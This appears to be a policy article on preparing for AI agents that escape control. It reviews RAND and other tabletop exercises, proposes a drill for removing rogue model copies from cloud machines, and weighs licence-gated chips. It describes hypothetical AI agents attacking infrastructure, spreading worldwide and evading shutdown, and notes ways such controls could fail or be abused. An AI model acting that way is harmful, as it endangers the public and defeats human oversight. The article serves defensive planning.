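The closest thing to a drill is a set of discussion exercises that RAND ran over two months starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports that four groups, 50 people in all, worked through the same scenario. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, 11 of them in the same session. The others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

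Participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. They first learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

The groups could not settle on a response until they knew who had attacked. They wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if it was China, but wanted China's help in locking down networks if it was a rogue AI. They found it very hard to do both, and asked for a back channel to Beijing that the two governments could set up before a crisis. Hugging Face did not know for several days whose agents had broken in, which suggests that this difficulty is realistic.

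Participants thought the US government would be poor at shutting down the affected machines. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario. Participants wanted a response plan, secure communications, backups for essential services and a way to identify compromised systems. They said the government had not done the thinking or built the capabilities needed for such a plan.

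These are informed opinions from two-hour discussions of a scenario that was already desperate. We can't learn from the exercises how long a cloud company would take to find a copy, or whether two countries could remove their copies at the same time.

| Exercise | Who ran it | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four discussions, 2025 | RAND | Rogue agents spreading worldwide | Poor ability to shut systems down; no plan |
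| Crisis simulation, April 2025 | Institute for Security and Technology | Possible loss of control at an AI company | An attendee said there was no plan or manual |
| Tabletop exercise, June 2024 | US cybersecurity agency, with companies | Security incident involving an AI system | Lessons for a playbook on sharing information |
| Company exercises | OpenAI | A range of scenarios | Not published |

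The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an April simulation in which participants had to act on ambiguous intelligence about an AI company while signs of foreign interference accumulated. Peter Huang, who attended, doubted that anyone could write a plan for every possible threat.

HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* reports that the US government's exercise, run by CISA, brought together more than 50 specialists from agencies and companies for four hours at a Microsoft site. CISA has since held a second, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Neither exercise appears to have involved an AI that had escaped control, but both are useful preparation because the same agencies and companies would have to share information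 if an AI did escape.

OpenAI said in October that its teams work through a range of possible crises, according to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a republished Axios report, says that AI companies' planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, who might legislate quickly after a disaster. Educating Congress may be politically sensible, but it would not help anyone find a copy of a model running on someone else's machine.

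No government, cloud provider or group of developers is publicly known to have rehearsed removing running copies from other people's machines, though some may have done so in secret. A basic rehearsal would be cheap. Several cloud companies could agree to host harmless copies of an open-weight model under false customer names, and a separate team could try to find them and get them all shut down within an hour.

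### Chips that stop without a licence

A longer-term idea is to make AI chips that can be stopped without their owner's cooperation. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that run only with a valid operating licence, according to Axios. If licences lasted 30 days, for example, a regulator could refuse to renew those of a data centre hosting rogue agents, and its chips would stop within a month.

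The licence would not show which model the chip was running. If an agent rented sixteen H100s from an honest cloud company, the hardware would be properly licensed, and someone would still have to discover the agent. The company could then close the account without using the licensing system. Licensing would therefore help most where the hardware's owner was unwilling to act or beyond the law's reach.

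As with a kill switch for models, a government could abuse licensing, and an attacker who stole the licensing keys might be able to shut down data centres or authorise chips that should stay off.

Versions of the technology already exist, but the think tank says they would need to be much harder to tamper with. Countries with access to the chips would also have to agree to put the mechanism in all cutting-edge chips. No major chipmaker appears to sell AI chips that a government can turn off this way. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, but not a way to turn them off. Even if chips that need a licence to run went on sale next year, the chips already in data centres would keep working without one, as would gaming chips that can run a small model.
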